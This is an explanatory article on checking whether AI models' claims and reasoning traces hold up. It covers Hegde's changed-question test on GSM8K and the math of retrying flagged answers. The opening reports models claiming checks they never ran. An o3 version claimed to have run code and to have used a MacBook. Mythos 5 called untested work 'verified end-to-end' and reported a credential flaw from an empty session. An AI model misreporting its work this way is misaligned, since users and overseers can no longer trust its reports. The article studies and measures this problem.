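A log is useful only if someone compares it with what the model reports, and models have sometimes reported checks they never ran. In April 2025, the research group Transluce found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool to do so. In one conversation, it claimed to have used a MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT.

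Newer models usually do have the tools, so a false claim is more likely to exaggerate a real check. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), an article about the card, the company screened 886 sessions in which its staff used a near-final version of Mythos 5 for everyday work. In 16 cases, the model claimed that work was done or verified when it was not, and in 41 cases it stated an unverified guess as fact.

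In one session, Mythos 5 edited a workflow for reporting revenue. It checked the workflow's types and structure, among other things, then described the change as "verified end-to-end" without ever having run the workflow. The user ran it immediately, and it failed. Each check could have caught some kind of error, but none tested whether the whole workflow ran.

In another case, Mythos 5 reported a flaw without running any check. It created a session to investigate a possible flaw in a system for storing passwords and other credentials, did nothing in it, and then reported that one customer's requests could end up using another customer's credentials. When the user objected, the model confirmed that the session contained "zero events".

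A third claim was out of date. The model described a set of code changes as "verified by tonight's run", although the code had changed again after the run. Reading the output of the run wouldn't have revealed this. The user would have had to compare the time of the run with the time of the last edit.

Finding sixteen cases in 886 sessions doesn't show how often such claims are false. We would also need to know how many times the model claimed to have verified something. Anthropic used Claude to screen the sessions for clear problems, so the screening may have missed false claims that nobody had challenged.

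The problem had become less common by September 2026 but persisted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that in automated tests, Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have completed tasks less often than earlier models. But in the company's own day-to-day use, the model still often exaggerates how complete its work is and "fails to verify important claims".

### Turning a trace into a program

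Most questions people ask a model don't come with a program to run. But if a trace consists of calculations, software can sometimes turn it into a program and test that. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, tried this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using Llama-2-7B-chat, an old and weak model. It got only 27.8% of the 1,319 test questions right, which left plenty of errors to study, but its error rates are weak evidence about current models.

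Hegde first tested how well wrong traces could be detected using only the question and the trace. Software extracted every equation and tested whether it was true. It also checked whether the trace used the numbers in the question, built each step on known values, and calculated what the question asked for. A classifier combined these signals with the words of the trace and separated wrong traces from right ones with an AUROC of 0.741.

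The main obstacle was that 67.1% of the wrong traces contained no false equation. In many of them, the model had misread the question or chosen a bad plan, then done the arithmetic correctly. The classifier flagged only 12% of the traces with a bad plan, while it mistakenly flagged 18% of the right traces.

One test question says that Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. The right answer is 18 dollars, but the model wrote:

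$$16\times3=48,\qquad 48-3=45,\qquad 45-4=41,\qquad 2\times41=82$$

Every equation is true. The mistake is that the model multiplied the number of eggs by the number eaten, which makes no sense here.

Hegde's method replaces each number in the trace with the quantity it came from in the question, or with the earlier step that produced it. The trace becomes a small program:

$$\text{answer}=\text{price}\times(\text{eggs}\times\text{eaten}-\text{eaten}-\text{baked})$$

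The software then changes one number in the question and runs the program to predict the new answer. If the price is 5 dollars instead of 2, the program gives 5 × 41 = 205. Finally, the model answers the changed question from scratch. If its answer matches the prediction, the test supports the trace, and if not, the test refutes it. These are the results for two changes to the egg problem:

| Change | Program's prediction | Model's new answer | Right answer | Result |
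| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price from 2 to 5 dollars | 205 | 450 | 45 | Refuted |
| Eggs from 16 to 32 | 178 | 72 | 50 | Refuted |

The right answers are included here only for comparison, and the method doesn't need them. It correctly refuted the trace both times, but partly by luck, because the model's new answers were wrong too. A sound trace would have led to the program price × (eggs − eaten − baked), which predicts 45 and 50. The model's answers of 450 and 72 would have refuted that trace as well.

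### Results of the changed-question test

The software found a suitable number to change in 937 of the 1,319 questions. The number had to appear only once in the question, for example, and changing it had to affect the predicted answer. For 847 of these questions, the software could also extract an answer from the original trace, with these results:

| Result | Right traces | Wrong traces | Share right |
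| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supported | 146 | 95 | 60.6% |
| Refuted | 122 | 484 | 20.1% |
| All | 268 | 579 | 31.6% |

A supported trace was almost twice as likely to be right as the average one. The test refuted 84% of the wrong traces but also 46% of the right ones, a far higher false-alarm rate than the coding agents' checks had. The rate was high in large part because the model answered only 28.6% of the changed questions correctly, and a sound trace usually needs a correct new answer to pass.

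In a separate test, Hegde compared the programs' predictions with the true answers to the changed questions. Programs from right traces predicted the true answer 77.9% of the time, compared with 7.2% for programs from wrong traces. This comparison requires an answer key, so it can't be run when a user asks a new question. But the result shows that a right trace from this model usually described a method that worked for other numbers too.

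The test also refuted 81% of the traces in which the model had chosen a bad plan or misread the question, cases where checking the equations had failed. Combining the two methods raised the AUROC from 0.740 to 0.773 on these 847 questions, though Hegde treats this result as exploratory.

The changed-question test measures whether the model behaves as its trace describes, not whether the method is right. If the model had made the same mistake with the new price and answered 205, the test would have supported the wrong trace. A stronger model should cause fewer false alarms because it answers more of the changed questions correctly. But if its remaining errors are more consistent, the test will miss more of them. Hegde did not test a stronger model.

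### Why better detection barely improved the answers

Hegde then had the model retry the questions that the first classifier had flagged. If $N$ is the number of flagged answers, $\pi$ the share of them that are wrong, $R$ the share of those wrong answers that a retry fixes, and $D$ the share of flagged right answers that a retry spoils, then the number of right answers changes by

$$\Delta=N\big(\pi R-(1-\pi)D\big)$$

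The change is positive only if $\pi>D/(R+D)$.

The classifier flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong and 67 were right. Retrying corrected 58 of the wrong answers (12.3%) but made 50 of the right ones wrong (74.6%), for a net gain of eight correct answers. At these rates, retrying helps only if more than 85.9% of the flagged answers are wrong. The actual share was just above that, at 87.6%. Using the changed-question test to help choose between the first and second answers gave a net gain of 15, which was not statistically significant.

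Even a perfect detector would have added only about 66 correct answers, or 5 percentage points, with the same number of retries and the same repair rate.

Repair was hard because most of the wrong traces contained nothing the model could reuse. Two thirds had no false equation to correct, and about half of the others went wrong in the first step. Hegde estimates that at most 16% of the wrong traces began with sound steps that the model could have kept. In the other cases, the model had to redo the whole problem, which it had just failed to solve.

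The coding agents did better, repairing 49% of the errors they had correctly detected, perhaps because a compiler or a failed test often shows where the problem is. Even if they spoiled every right solution that raised a false alarm, by the same formula acting on error signals would fix more solutions than it spoiled if more than 67% of the signals were right, and 93% were. The individual figures for all ten models also exceed this threshold, so the agents generally gained by acting on the errors their checks reported. This benefit did not extend to wrong solutions that passed the checks, because an agent that believes its work is finished has no reason to repair it.
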